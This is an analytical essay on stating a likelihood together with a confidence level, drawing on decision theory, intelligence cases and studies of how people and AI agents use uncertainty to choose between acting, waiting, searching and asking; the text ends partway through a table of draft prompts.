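Expected utility theory doesn't allow this pattern. If the payoffs already measure how much the person values each outcome, multiplying them all by 1,000 can't turn a good bet into a bad one. Hill's rule matches the common view that a hunch is good enough for choosing a restaurant but not for starting a war. But the evidence doesn't determine how much confidence each level of stakes requires, so someone still has to decide that.

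### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against letting ranges guide choices uses a pair of bets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who receives two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers. Elga holds that refusing both would be irrational.

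A person with an exact probability will never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose the person's range is 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking at some probabilities in that range but not at others, so it seems reasonable either to take it or to refuse it. The same is true of Bet B. If the person may refuse each bet, they may refuse both and turn down the certain $5 they would get from taking both.

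Elga considers several stricter rules and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price. Under another rule, refusing Bet A narrows the range to 60–80%, which makes Bet B attractive. But this rule would also require a person who chose to wear a rain poncho to become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

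Other rules let the person refuse Bet B on its own but not after refusing Bet A, either because the second refusal would break a plan or because it would complete an irrational sequence. Elga replies that Bet B offers the same money in both situations, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat them differently.

Levi accepted that a reasonable person might refuse both bets. *Combining Bets* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, had already described a similar pair. It suggests that refusing either bet may be permissible even though refusing both is not. This is close to the rule about sequences that Elga rejects.

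A more damaging reply showed that Elga had been wrong about the maximin rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) credits the correction to Teddy Seidenfeld and, independently, to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and concedes that the rule "escapes the criticisms" in the original paper. With a range of 10% to 80%, the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B, so a maximin bettor who considers each bet alone refuses both. But a maximin bettor who looks ahead can see that they would take Bet B after taking Bet A, which guarantees $5, and would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A, which leaves them with nothing, so they take both.

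A drawback of the correction is that the maximin rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. The informant who always lies or always tells the truth is an example. Before the informant speaks, a bet that wins $15 if a fair coin landed heads and loses $10 otherwise is worth $2.50. Afterwards, the chance of heads ranges from 0 to 1 whatever the informant said, so the maximin bettor refuses the bet. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to $2.50 to decide before hearing the informant.

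The correction also depends on knowing which bets will be offered. People often face choices one at a time, without knowing what the next will be. A maximin bettor who didn't know about Bet B would still refuse Bet A, and then refuse Bet B.

*Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, points out that exact probabilities have serious difficulties of their own in representing agnosticism. Even if Elga is right, the argument shows at most that a bettor needs an exact probability. The bettor can still report how much that probability would change with more evidence, so the argument doesn't count against paired statements.

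### Al-Kibar and Abbottabad

Friedman and Zeckhauser use two presidential decisions to show how confidence affects choices. President Bush decided not to strike the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 partly because the CIA had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, although analysts were almost certain that it was military. Another reason was that waiting carried little risk, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. The agencies still had ways to learn more, and the problem might be resolved without American action, as it was when Israel bombed the site later that year.

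By spring 2011, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%, but the agencies had run out of feasible ways to learn more. Each further delay made it more likely that the people inside would notice the surveillance or leave. President Obama ordered the raid. In the waiting example, this corresponds to an estimate that stays at 60% while the chance of losing the opportunity grows.

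According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the analysts had greater certainty, more reliable evidence and more agreement about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad. If so, a president who required high confidence before using force would have had more reason to strike the reactor than the compound. Responsiveness explains why the two presidents did the opposite.

This comparison is hard to reconcile with their earlier remark that analysts had "no reliable evidence" for the view that al-Kibar was military. The evidence may have been poor in both cases and worse for Abbottabad. The decisions also carried different risks, since one was about bombing another state's reactor and the other about raiding a house. The accounts come from memoirs by two CIA officials, Michael Hayden and Michael Morell, who wrote after they knew the outcomes. The cases are good illustrations of the value of waiting, but we can't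 tell from them how much it influenced either president.

The difference between these two estimates for Abbottabad matters only if the decision would change at some probability between them. If a failed raid did as much harm as a successful one did good, the raid would break even at 50%, and both 60% and 95% would justify going ahead. If failure did four times as much harm as success did good, the break-even point would be 80%. The official who said 95% should then have supported the raid, and the one who said 60% should have opposed it. In that case, Obama needed to know why they disagreed before choosing.

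Friedman and Zeckhauser also give an ethical reason to care about reliability. Many people think governments shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence, even if the harm would probably do some good. American criminal courts, for instance, exclude hearsay and usually require jurors to be unanimous. A defender of expected utility could subtract utility for unjustified harm, but the amount would depend on how good the evidence was, so the calculation would still require a statement about the evidence as well as a likelihood.

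### Stating how far an estimate would move

People who are unsure of an estimate often make it vague, for example by saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" instead of 0.37. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this loses information. Lewis would keep the 0.37 and say how resilient it is, either by adding that another hour of thought would probably double or halve it, or by giving a standard error of about 0.1.

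If a forecaster says that an hour's thought could double an estimate of 0.37 to 0.74 or halve it to 0.185, a reader can calculate the value of waiting. If 0.37 is the average of what the forecaster expects to think later, the estimate must have a one-in-three chance of rising and a two-in-three chance of falling. Suppose, as before, that acting gains 10 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. At 0.37 or 0.185, it is better to do nothing. At 0.74, acting is worth 4.8, so the hour's thought is worth a third of that, or 1.6. A reader could not calculate this from "Roughly 0.4, low confidence".

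The standard error is less useful for deciding whether to wait, because it doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty an hour could remove. A forecaster might be just as unsure after the hour as before. Lewis's wording also makes the claim easier to test, since the forecaster can spend the hour and see how far the estimate moves.

One practical drawback of the proposal is that a listener may take a figure such as 37% as a sign of expertise and pay less attention to the words that follow. A resilience estimate is also unnecessary for minor decisions, such as whether to go to the shops, but adding a sentence takes little effort when the decision is important. In June 2022 Lewis published a follow-up, *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*. The advice in its title fits the Abbottabad decision, where the advisers were still uncertain but more study had stopped helping.

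### What an AI agent needs to choose between acting, searching and asking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web, running code or asking its user a question. It faces the value-of-waiting problem many times in one task. Suppose it thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true and faces the same payoffs of 10 and −10. A search reduces the payoff by 0.5 and could move the estimate to 70% or 50%. A question to the user reduces the payoff by 1 and could move the estimate to 90% or 30%. The search result would not improve the expected payoff, so the agent would lose 0.5 by searching. The user's answer would improve it by 2, for a net gain of 1, so the agent should ask. The agent could not work this out from "60%, low confidence", which leaves out how far each action could move the estimate.

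*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and predicts the likely answers to several questions. For each question, it estimates how much the answer would improve its best action on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the question only if the result is positive.

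A common alternative is to ask questions until the model's stated confidence passes a fixed threshold, but this ignores the stakes. In one test, a correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. A question that deducts 0.1 points and raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points is worth asking for the diagnosis, where it gains 0.5 points on average, but not for the animal, where it gains 0.05. Across 20 combinations of task and deduction, the agent matched or beat the best alternatives in 18, even though the researchers had tuned the thresholds for each task. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, but the argument about stakes doesn't depend on the model.

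*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a similar rule for searching. If a search multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor γ, the agent should search when γ times its expected accuracy after the search is at least its likelihood of answering correctly now. In the paper's test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, got 22.6% of factual questions right from memory and 57.8% right when it always searched. With γ at 0.6, it should search when its current likelihood is below about 35%. With γ at 0.2, the cut-off is about 12%. If its likelihood is 20%, it should therefore search in the first case and answer immediately in the second.

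The rule requires two figures, but a model's stated confidence normally gives only the likelihood that it is correct now. Ding and colleagues used the model's average accuracy for the other figure, so they couldn't use the rule to identify which questions a search would help with most. Even the stated confidence needed a large correction. Adjusting it using past results reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

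They also tested whether the model could use such probabilities well. In a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize, each check reduced the prize's value. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it received the probabilities and 23% when it didn't. If it didn't reason before answering, the figure was 20% even with the probabilities. On the factual questions, supplying the likelihoods raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. A small model can apparently do the reasoning in a simple game, but that doesn't guarantee a large benefit when the probabilities are estimates.

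An agent's next step should also depend on why its confidence is low. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a request to "find me a shirt". The agent should choose carefully if its confidence is low because the shop sells many similar shirts, but it should ask the user if the request leaves out the colour or size. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish these cases, so Matsnev had agents report one figure for confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request was. A high enough figure for incompleteness automatically triggered a question.

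Matsnev removed important details from half the tasks in two sets, one based on online shopping and the other on household chores. On the household tasks, the agents' score for asking when, and only when, they should was 73% higher on average than with a simple prompt for a single confidence figure. It was 36% higher than with a method that also kept a record of past confidence. Some of the gain may come from the automatic trigger rather than the separate figures. The figure for incompleteness also covers only one weakness in the evidence, which the user can fix, and doesn't measure confidence in the evidence as a whole.

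Newer models still struggle to judge which missing facts matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated user knew facts that were missing from the records. In one task, vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first could change the best plan. A missing fact can also change the expected profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but didn't change the best blend.

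In 58% of the tasks, the first plan from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, was unworkable. On a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an unworkable one, its plans averaged 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. It could solve the problems but didn't find out what it needed to know. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that could change the plan and 32–41% of similar facts that couldn't. On most of the larger tasks, they showed no preference for the useful facts, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task.

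Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user. When the agent's plan was wrong, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact the agent needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent developed with the simulated user could learn to act first and rely on being corrected, which would work less well with real people.

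## How readers take a likelihood and a confidence level together

Stating a likelihood and a confidence level together can improve a decision only if the reader understands both. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance that a government will fall and adds that confidence in the evidence is low. If the analyst has already allowed for the weak evidence, the reader should keep 70% as the best estimate but accept that a wide range of other figures is defensible. Readers can go wrong by ignoring the confidence level, or by treating it as a correction and lowering the 70%.

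### Officials judging three proposed operations

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers use information about the evidence. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 officials on a mid-career course at the National War College. Just over half were American military officers, and the rest were civilians from national security agencies or officers from other countries.

Each official read about a raid to rescue five hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel in response to a reported plot. In the hostage case, each official saw a randomly chosen estimate from analysts, either 60% or 75%, of the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. The estimates were 80% or 95% that the drone's target had been correctly identified, and 10% or 25% that the plot was real.

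Three statements about the basis for the estimate also varied at random: whether the analysts had little reliable evidence or a large amount, whether their disagreement was minimal or significant, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The officials then rated their agreement with four statements about the proposal on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each change in the information moved the average rating.

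| Change in what officials read | Approve the proposal | Gather more information first | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| A large amount of reliable evidence, not little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement, not significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Assessment unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

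Probability and all three dimensions of confidence influenced the officials' judgments, although the effect of reliable evidence on approval was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Nobody asked the officials what probability they had in mind after reading everything, so some may simply have lowered the 60% when the evidence was weak, which would also have reduced their support. But this can't explain how they used the statement about further investigation. That statement affected their wish for more information about as much as 15 points of probability did, but had almost no effect on their ethical judgments, which the probability clearly influenced. They seem to have understood the statement as a separate fact about the estimate.

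Friedman and Zeckhauser looked more closely at willingness to delay. The next table gives the average agreement, out of 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

| | Further work could change the assessment | Further work is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when further work could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts disagreed. If further work was unlikely to change it, disagreement made them noticeably more willing to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that officials first considered whether they would learn anything by waiting and, if not, still hesitated to act while the analysts disagreed.

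That hesitation is hard to justify if nothing more can be learned. In the hostage scenario, officials even read that the rebels might move the hostages. They may have wanted time to hear why the analysts disagreed, as Obama did before the Abbottabad raid. But the average rating was above the midpoint of 4 even when the analysts largely agreed and expected no change, so the officials may have found it too easy to ask for more information.

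These officials read plain descriptions of the evidence and never saw a label such as "low confidence". Intelligence reports often give readers the label.

### Readers who treat a confidence level as a correction

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, studied how people interpret likelihood and confidence labels in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants. The first included 41 intelligence analysts. Changing the confidence term moved participants' estimates up or down more than it changed the width of their ranges, though it should affect the width more.

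Suppose a reader takes "likely" with high confidence to mean 65–75%. With low confidence, the range should widen to something like 50–90%, still centred on 70%. A reader who confuses likelihood with confidence might instead lower the range to 50–60% without widening it.

Moving the estimate can be reasonable, since the analyst may not have allowed for weak sources and a range close to 100% can widen only downwards. But neither reason explains why the width of the range changed so little. The analysts in the sample also confused likelihood with confidence, so professional experience doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. The climate experts whom Kause and colleagues surveyed moved their estimates too, but they also widened their ranges.

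Many people may not have a stable range in mind. Irwin and Mandel asked for best estimates and for upper and lower limits at different points, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave answers for "likely" and "unlikely" that contradicted each other. The width of a range is therefore a noisy measure, and the experiments could have missed a small effect on it.

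Ordinary language partly explains the confusion. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes an analysis of *New York Times* articles, in which writers tended to use "likely" and "chance" for outcomes with outside evidence such as frequencies, and "sure" and "confident" for what someone knew or believed. Intelligence agencies want to make a similar distinction. But people attach percentages to both kinds of word. In another study that Teigen cites, people said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race, but "it is 60% certain" for the same result. A reader who sees "confidence" beside a likelihood can easily mistake it for another probability.

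### Printing numbers beside probability words

Ho and colleagues found that readers of climate reports misread probability words that appear on their own, a problem with a simple partial solution. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports that used terms from ICD 203, such as "likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official range for the term.

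One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the official table, and a third could hover over a term to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)".

| Format | Overlap with the official range | Overlap on a more lenient measure | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
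| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The lenient measure, from *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), is the share of each person's range that lies inside the official one. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% agrees with the official definition, but scores only 60% on the original measure because their range is narrower than the official one. The lenient measure raised every figure, but brackets remained clearly the best format.

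The link and the hovering text had little effect, partly because about half the participants never used them. Putting the numbers in brackets worked better, but participants in that group could often just copy them. The experiment shows that participants understood the intended meaning, but it does not show whether they believed it or would have made better decisions.

A bracketed range could also confuse readers of a paired statement. They might take 55–80% for the analyst's own range of uncertainty, but it defines "likely" and stays the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. A forecaster who has a single figure can avoid this by printing that figure, such as "67%", instead.

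Analysts may resist numerical probabilities at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff worried that the figures would look like scientific measurements but got used to them.

### Explaining the reason for low confidence

Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested whether numbers could help readers understand the confidence level as well. Participants read about three overseas military operations, translated the analysts' judgments into numbers and said whether they supported approving or delaying each operation. Duke compared four formats:

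- probability and confidence phrases in the text, with no numbers
- the same phrases with a table giving the range for each probability phrase
- the same phrases with a table whose ranges changed with the confidence level
- a probability phrase followed in the text by a range that changed with the confidence level.

In the last two formats, for example, "likely" might mean 60–75% with high confidence and 50–85% with low confidence, which almost amounts to an instruction for interpreting the label.

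In experiments with 275 and 796 people, the numbers helped participants understand the probability phrases but not confidence. They still didn't match the width of their ranges, or their decisions, to the confidence level, so a better table is unlikely to solve the problem Irwin and Mandel found.

Telling readers where the analyst's uncertainty came from was more promising. In a further experiment with 510 people, doing so made support for the operations match the confidence level more closely. This result fits those from the National War College, where officials responded to descriptions of the evidence. It may also help explain why readers of the Defense Intelligence Agency's notices in 1976 liked percentages but showed little interest in letter grades for the sources.

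Duke's result is still only limited support for giving reasons, because it comes from one experiment and being more cautious when confidence is low isn't always the better decision, especially when nobody can learn more.

### When a confidence rating makes choices worse

In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) paid participants according to their choices, so the best choice can be calculated. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. They saw a chart of forecast wind speeds with an uncertainty band and chose whether to turn the circuit off. A correct choice earned 5 cents, turning the circuit off cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed 50 miles per hour cost 10 cents. With these payments, turning it off was the better choice if the chance of such a wind was above 35%.

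In the first experiment, with 296 people, some charts also had a line of text saying that the forecasters' confidence was low or high. The low-confidence text made people more likely to turn the circuit off when the chance of a dangerous wind was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. All of these shifts were towards the choice with the lower expected payment. The high-confidence text made little difference except at 95%, where it made people slightly more likely to turn the circuit off.

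The confidence rating gave participants no useful information, because the researchers had set the outcomes to match the percentages behind the charts whatever the rating, and participants couldn't wait for a better forecast. Participants didn't know this and could reasonably have suspected that a low-confidence forecast was less accurate. But even someone who lowered a 75% chance to 50% should still have turned the circuit off. The rating seems to have made people less sure what to do, without helping them judge whether their doubt should affect the decision.

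In two more experiments, the rating appeared as an icon or as a change to the band itself, and several of these designs had effects similar to those of text. Participants associated red, yellow and green icons with danger much more than they did the other icons, so a red mark meaning "weak evidence" could look like a warning that the event itself is likely or harmful.

Charts don't remove the need for clear definitions either. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts that showed probability with words or with the thickness or darkness of lines. Words conveyed the intended probability better than thickness did, and about as well as darkness. Even with words, participants didn't fully follow the official definitions.

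### How users respond to an AI system's uncertainty

Users of AI systems also don't agree on what a chatbot's "confidence" means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some thought a confidence percentage was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

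Most of these users preferred percentages to labels, but many also wanted to know where the figure came from and to see the sources. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each view is, but their views show that the words "low confidence", added to an AI system's forecast, could mean very different things to different users.

The researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, either right or wrong, to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label (in a more prominent bubble for some people), a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with wording that expressed confidence, or no indicator. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on people's first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever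 indicator they saw.

The version with sources and confidence wording came closest to pairing a likelihood with a confidence level, but it didn't state the likelihood separately. A user couldn't learn from it that a claim was 60% likely and that the evidence for that estimate was weak.

Other experiments show that hedged answers can change what users do. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a 2025 paper, summarises earlier findings that when a model uses first-person wording such as "I'm not sure", people check its answers more often and rely less on wrong ones. But these studies typically recorded only whether a user accepted or rejected the model's suggestion, so they can't show whether users lowered their probability estimate, widened their range or became more cautious.

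More information about uncertainty can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for the relations within an answer and for the answer as a whole. When users saw it for relations, they clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches and said they relied more on the AI. Showing it for individual tokens made users agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect its errors. A detailed statement about the evidence could have a similar effect if users rely on it instead of looking at the evidence.

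The AI study closest to testing two kinds of uncertainty is *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which concerns systems that prescribe medicines. It presents clinicians with one case where the uncertainty was inherent and another where the system lacked knowledge. About 60% said the cases required fundamentally different approaches to review. When the uncertainty was inherent, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to abstain. When the system lacked knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted it to abstain.

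This suggests that professionals want to know why an AI system is uncertain. But the clinicians stated preferences about hypothetical cases, which contrasted uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from ignorance, not a likelihood with the quality of the evidence for it. None of these AI studies gave users both a likelihood and a separate rating of the evidence behind it.

### Writing a paired statement for an AI system

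The best available advice therefore comes mainly from research on human analysts and forecasters.

| Design choice | Evidence from human reports and forecasts | Evidence from AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Print a number for the likelihood | Good evidence that it helps readers understand probability words, from Wintle and colleagues | Warren and colleagues tested percentages, but not in a paired statement |
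| Use separate sentences for likelihood and confidence | ICD 203 requires this, but none of these experiments compared it with a single sentence | Untested |
| Give the reason for the confidence level | Some support from Duke | Users ask for reasons, but their effect in a paired statement is untested |
| Say whether more evidence could change the likelihood | Officials used this when deciding whether to wait, as Friedman and Zeckhauser found | Untested in a paired statement |
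| Say whether the likelihood already allows for weak evidence | Untested in these experiments | Untested |

An AI system that followed this advice might write: "There is a 60% chance that the candidate will win. I found only two small polls, both from last month, and this figure already allows for that weak evidence. A larger poll is due on Friday and could move the estimate to anywhere between 45% and 75%." This answer avoids the word "confidence", which users interpret in many ways. Users also learn that they could wait for the larger poll. The answer is longer than "60%, low confidence", so it may suit an important decision better than a casual question.

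Researchers could test this wording by giving everyone the same 60% likelihood, varying the strength of the evidence behind it, and asking each person for a best estimate, a range and a choice between acting and waiting. If the wording works, best estimates should be about the same for strong and weak evidence, ranges should be wider for weak evidence, and more people should wait when Friday's poll could change their decision.

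*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt to test paired statements. Participants see an AI system's verdict on a factual claim and how certain the system is, along with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. They then choose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The adapted experiment would also need payments like those in the wind experiment, so that researchers could tell useful caution from needless delay.

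## Asking a language model for both

The simplest way to get a paired statement from an AI system is to ask for one. Researchers who ask a model about its uncertainty usually request one number. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that one number isn't enough. They also asked each model how unsure it was about its own probabilities.

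One of their examples is the question "Which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup?" It has several defensible answers, because England and Wales hosted the tournament together and both belong to the United Kingdom. Like the two election forecasters, two models might split probability among these answers in the same way, one because it has full information about the tournament and the other because it has none.

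### Four kinds of prompt

Each method starts with a list of candidate answers. If the question doesn't supply options, the model lists every answer that could be correct on some reasonable reading of the question.

With the first prompt, the model states the most it would pay for a bet on each answer, where a bet pays $1 if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The idea comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a fair price. The prices must add up to exactly $1. If exactly one answer can be correct and the prices add up to $1.20, someone who buys every bet pays $1.20 and gets back $1. A program checks the total and repeats the request until the prices add up to $1. The entropy of the prices then measures how widely the model spreads its belief across the answers. For example, prices of $0.50 for England, $0.29 for the United Kingdom, $0.20 for Wales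 and $0.01 for India give about 1.5 bits, and a price of $1 for a single answer gives 0.

The reasoning about fair prices fails for ambiguous questions. If England and the United Kingdom are both acceptable answers, both bets pay out and each is worth nearly $1, but the prompt requires the prices to total $1. The prices therefore show how the model divides its belief among the answers, not the chance that each one is correct.

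Yang and colleagues call this first-order uncertainty, by which they mean doubt that comes from the question itself. Their other three prompts are for second-order uncertainty, or doubt about the probabilities:

- For a probability interval, the model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. The lower figures can't add up to more than 1.
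- For a credal set, several models, or several runs of one model, each give an ordinary probability for every answer. The lowest and highest figures form the interval.
- For possibility scores, the model rates how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1, and does the same for "a different answer" that isn't on the list. These scores don't have to add up to anything, so the model can treat an unlisted answer as plausible without lowering the other scores.

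### Turning intervals into one score

For a single answer, the second-order score is the width of its interval. Suppose the careful election forecaster gives each of two candidates a 48–52% chance of winning, and the uninformed one gives each 10–90%. Both intervals are centred on 50%, but their widths are 0.04 and 0.80.

A question with many answers needs one score for the whole list. Yang and colleagues define it as the widest interval for any group of answers, such as "England or Wales". Four answers form 16 groups and 20 answers form more than a million, so they use an upper limit that is much easier to calculate:

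score ≤ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

The limit holds because a group's lower probability is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, and its upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers outside it. The gap between the two is therefore at most 1 minus the sum of all the lower probabilities on the list.

Suppose a model gives England 30–60%, Wales 10–40%, the United Kingdom 10–40% and India 0–5%. The lower probabilities add up to 0.5, so the limit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The exact score is 0.35, so the shortcut can overstate the imprecision considerably. With only two answers and consistent intervals, the limit and the exact score are equal.

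Possibility scores need a different calculation, which divides the second-highest score by the highest. If England gets 1.0 and the United Kingdom gets 0.8, the result is 0.8, which is high because the two scores are close.

### A test with shifted letters

No one can look up how unsure a model should be about a real question, so Yang and colleagues made an artificial task in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty. The task's rule moves each letter of a word 13 places along the alphabet and then brings the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. They also randomly changed some output letters to lower case. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, received examples of the rule and had to apply it to a new word.

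Changing random letters to lower case makes several outputs correct, and no number of examples can show which letters will change, so this randomness should raise only the first-order score. More examples make the rule clearer, so they should lower only the second-order score.

The first half of this prediction held up well. With 80 examples, the researchers raised the chance of a lower-case letter from 0 to 50%. The betting score and ordinary uncertainty (1 minus the stated confidence) both rose roughly in a straight line. The intervals from one model and from several runs hardly changed, though the possibility scores were somewhat sensitive to the noise.

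Next, Yang and colleagues fixed the noise at 25% and varied the number of examples from 0 to 80. The interval narrowed as the model made fewer errors, but its plain confidence did not reflect the improvement. The credal and possibility scores also fell. They did not report the betting prices for this test, so the results don't show that extra examples left the first-order score unchanged.

This is still encouraging, because a model gave a narrower interval when it had more evidence. But the model could see how many examples there were, so it may have narrowed its interval because a longer list usually means better evidence, without judging how well these examples established the rule.

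### Results on real questions

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the scores could separate right answers from wrong ones. They used 200 questions from each of three collections and repeated each test five times with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which newer models have since replaced. One collection, MMLU-Pro, contains difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The other two, AmbigQA and MAQA, contain open-ended questions, and for this test the researchers kept only those with one correct answer.

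The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| What the model gives | MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | AmbigQA, GPT-5 | AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.859 | 0.733 | 0.776 | 0.669 |
| Four best answers, using the confidence in the top one | 0.873 | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.670 |
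| Probability interval | 0.862 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Credal set from five runs | 0.880 | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.598 |
| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.786 | 0.743 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, the interval was only 0.003 better than plain confidence, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.02 between repeats of plain confidence. On AmbigQA the interval was slightly worse. Gemini's gain of 0.053 on MMLU-Pro is more convincing, but about 0.03 of it also appears when Gemini just lists its four best answers, so some of the benefit may come from thinking about alternatives. Intervals were the most consistent method overall, with the best average rank of the ten compared.

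The test also measures the wrong thing for a paired statement, because the likelihood is what should predict whether an answer is right. An interval's width can predict this too, partly because any range close to 0% or 100% has to be narrow. So answers that a model rates as almost certain will tend to have narrow intervals even if it has hardly any evidence for them.

Another test came closer to assessing the second statement. For some questions, researchers had estimated the right probability of each answer from how often it appeared with the question in a large collection of text. Yang and colleagues measured how far each model's own probabilities were from these estimates. The interval-based scores tracked this distance more consistently than other methods. The distance measures the error in a model's probabilities, which is related to weak evidence but not the same, since a model with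 weak evidence can be close to the right probability by luck.

They also compared the intervals with the answers the models chose on AmbigQA. The models most often chose the answer with the highest lower probability, consistent with the maximin rule. This may mean that the intervals reflect how the models choose, or that the models gave the highest lower probability to an answer they already preferred.

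Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model's stated uncertainty is approximately rational, which nobody can fully verify, and if the model interprets the prompts correctly. The model must also recognise the alternative answers, because it can't report ambiguity it hasn't noticed. Most of the tests used questions with short answers. None of these questions shows how a model would divide its doubt between the two scores when only one outcome can occur but which one is uncertain, as in an election.

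### Asking about the evidence directly

An interval alone doesn't describe the evidence behind it. If a model gives 40–80%, a reader can't tell whether its sources are poor, good sources conflict, or the model wrote a wide range because the prompt asked for one. The words "plausible" and "defensible" also don't specify how unlikely a probability must be before the model excludes it. Of the three dimensions of confidence, an interval covers the range of reasonable opinion but not the reliability of the evidence or responsiveness to new information.

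A developer could ask about each dimension separately. The prompts below are an illustration, and nobody has tested them.

| What the developer wants | Draft prompt |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Give one probability that the claim is true. Allow for any weakness in your evidence." |
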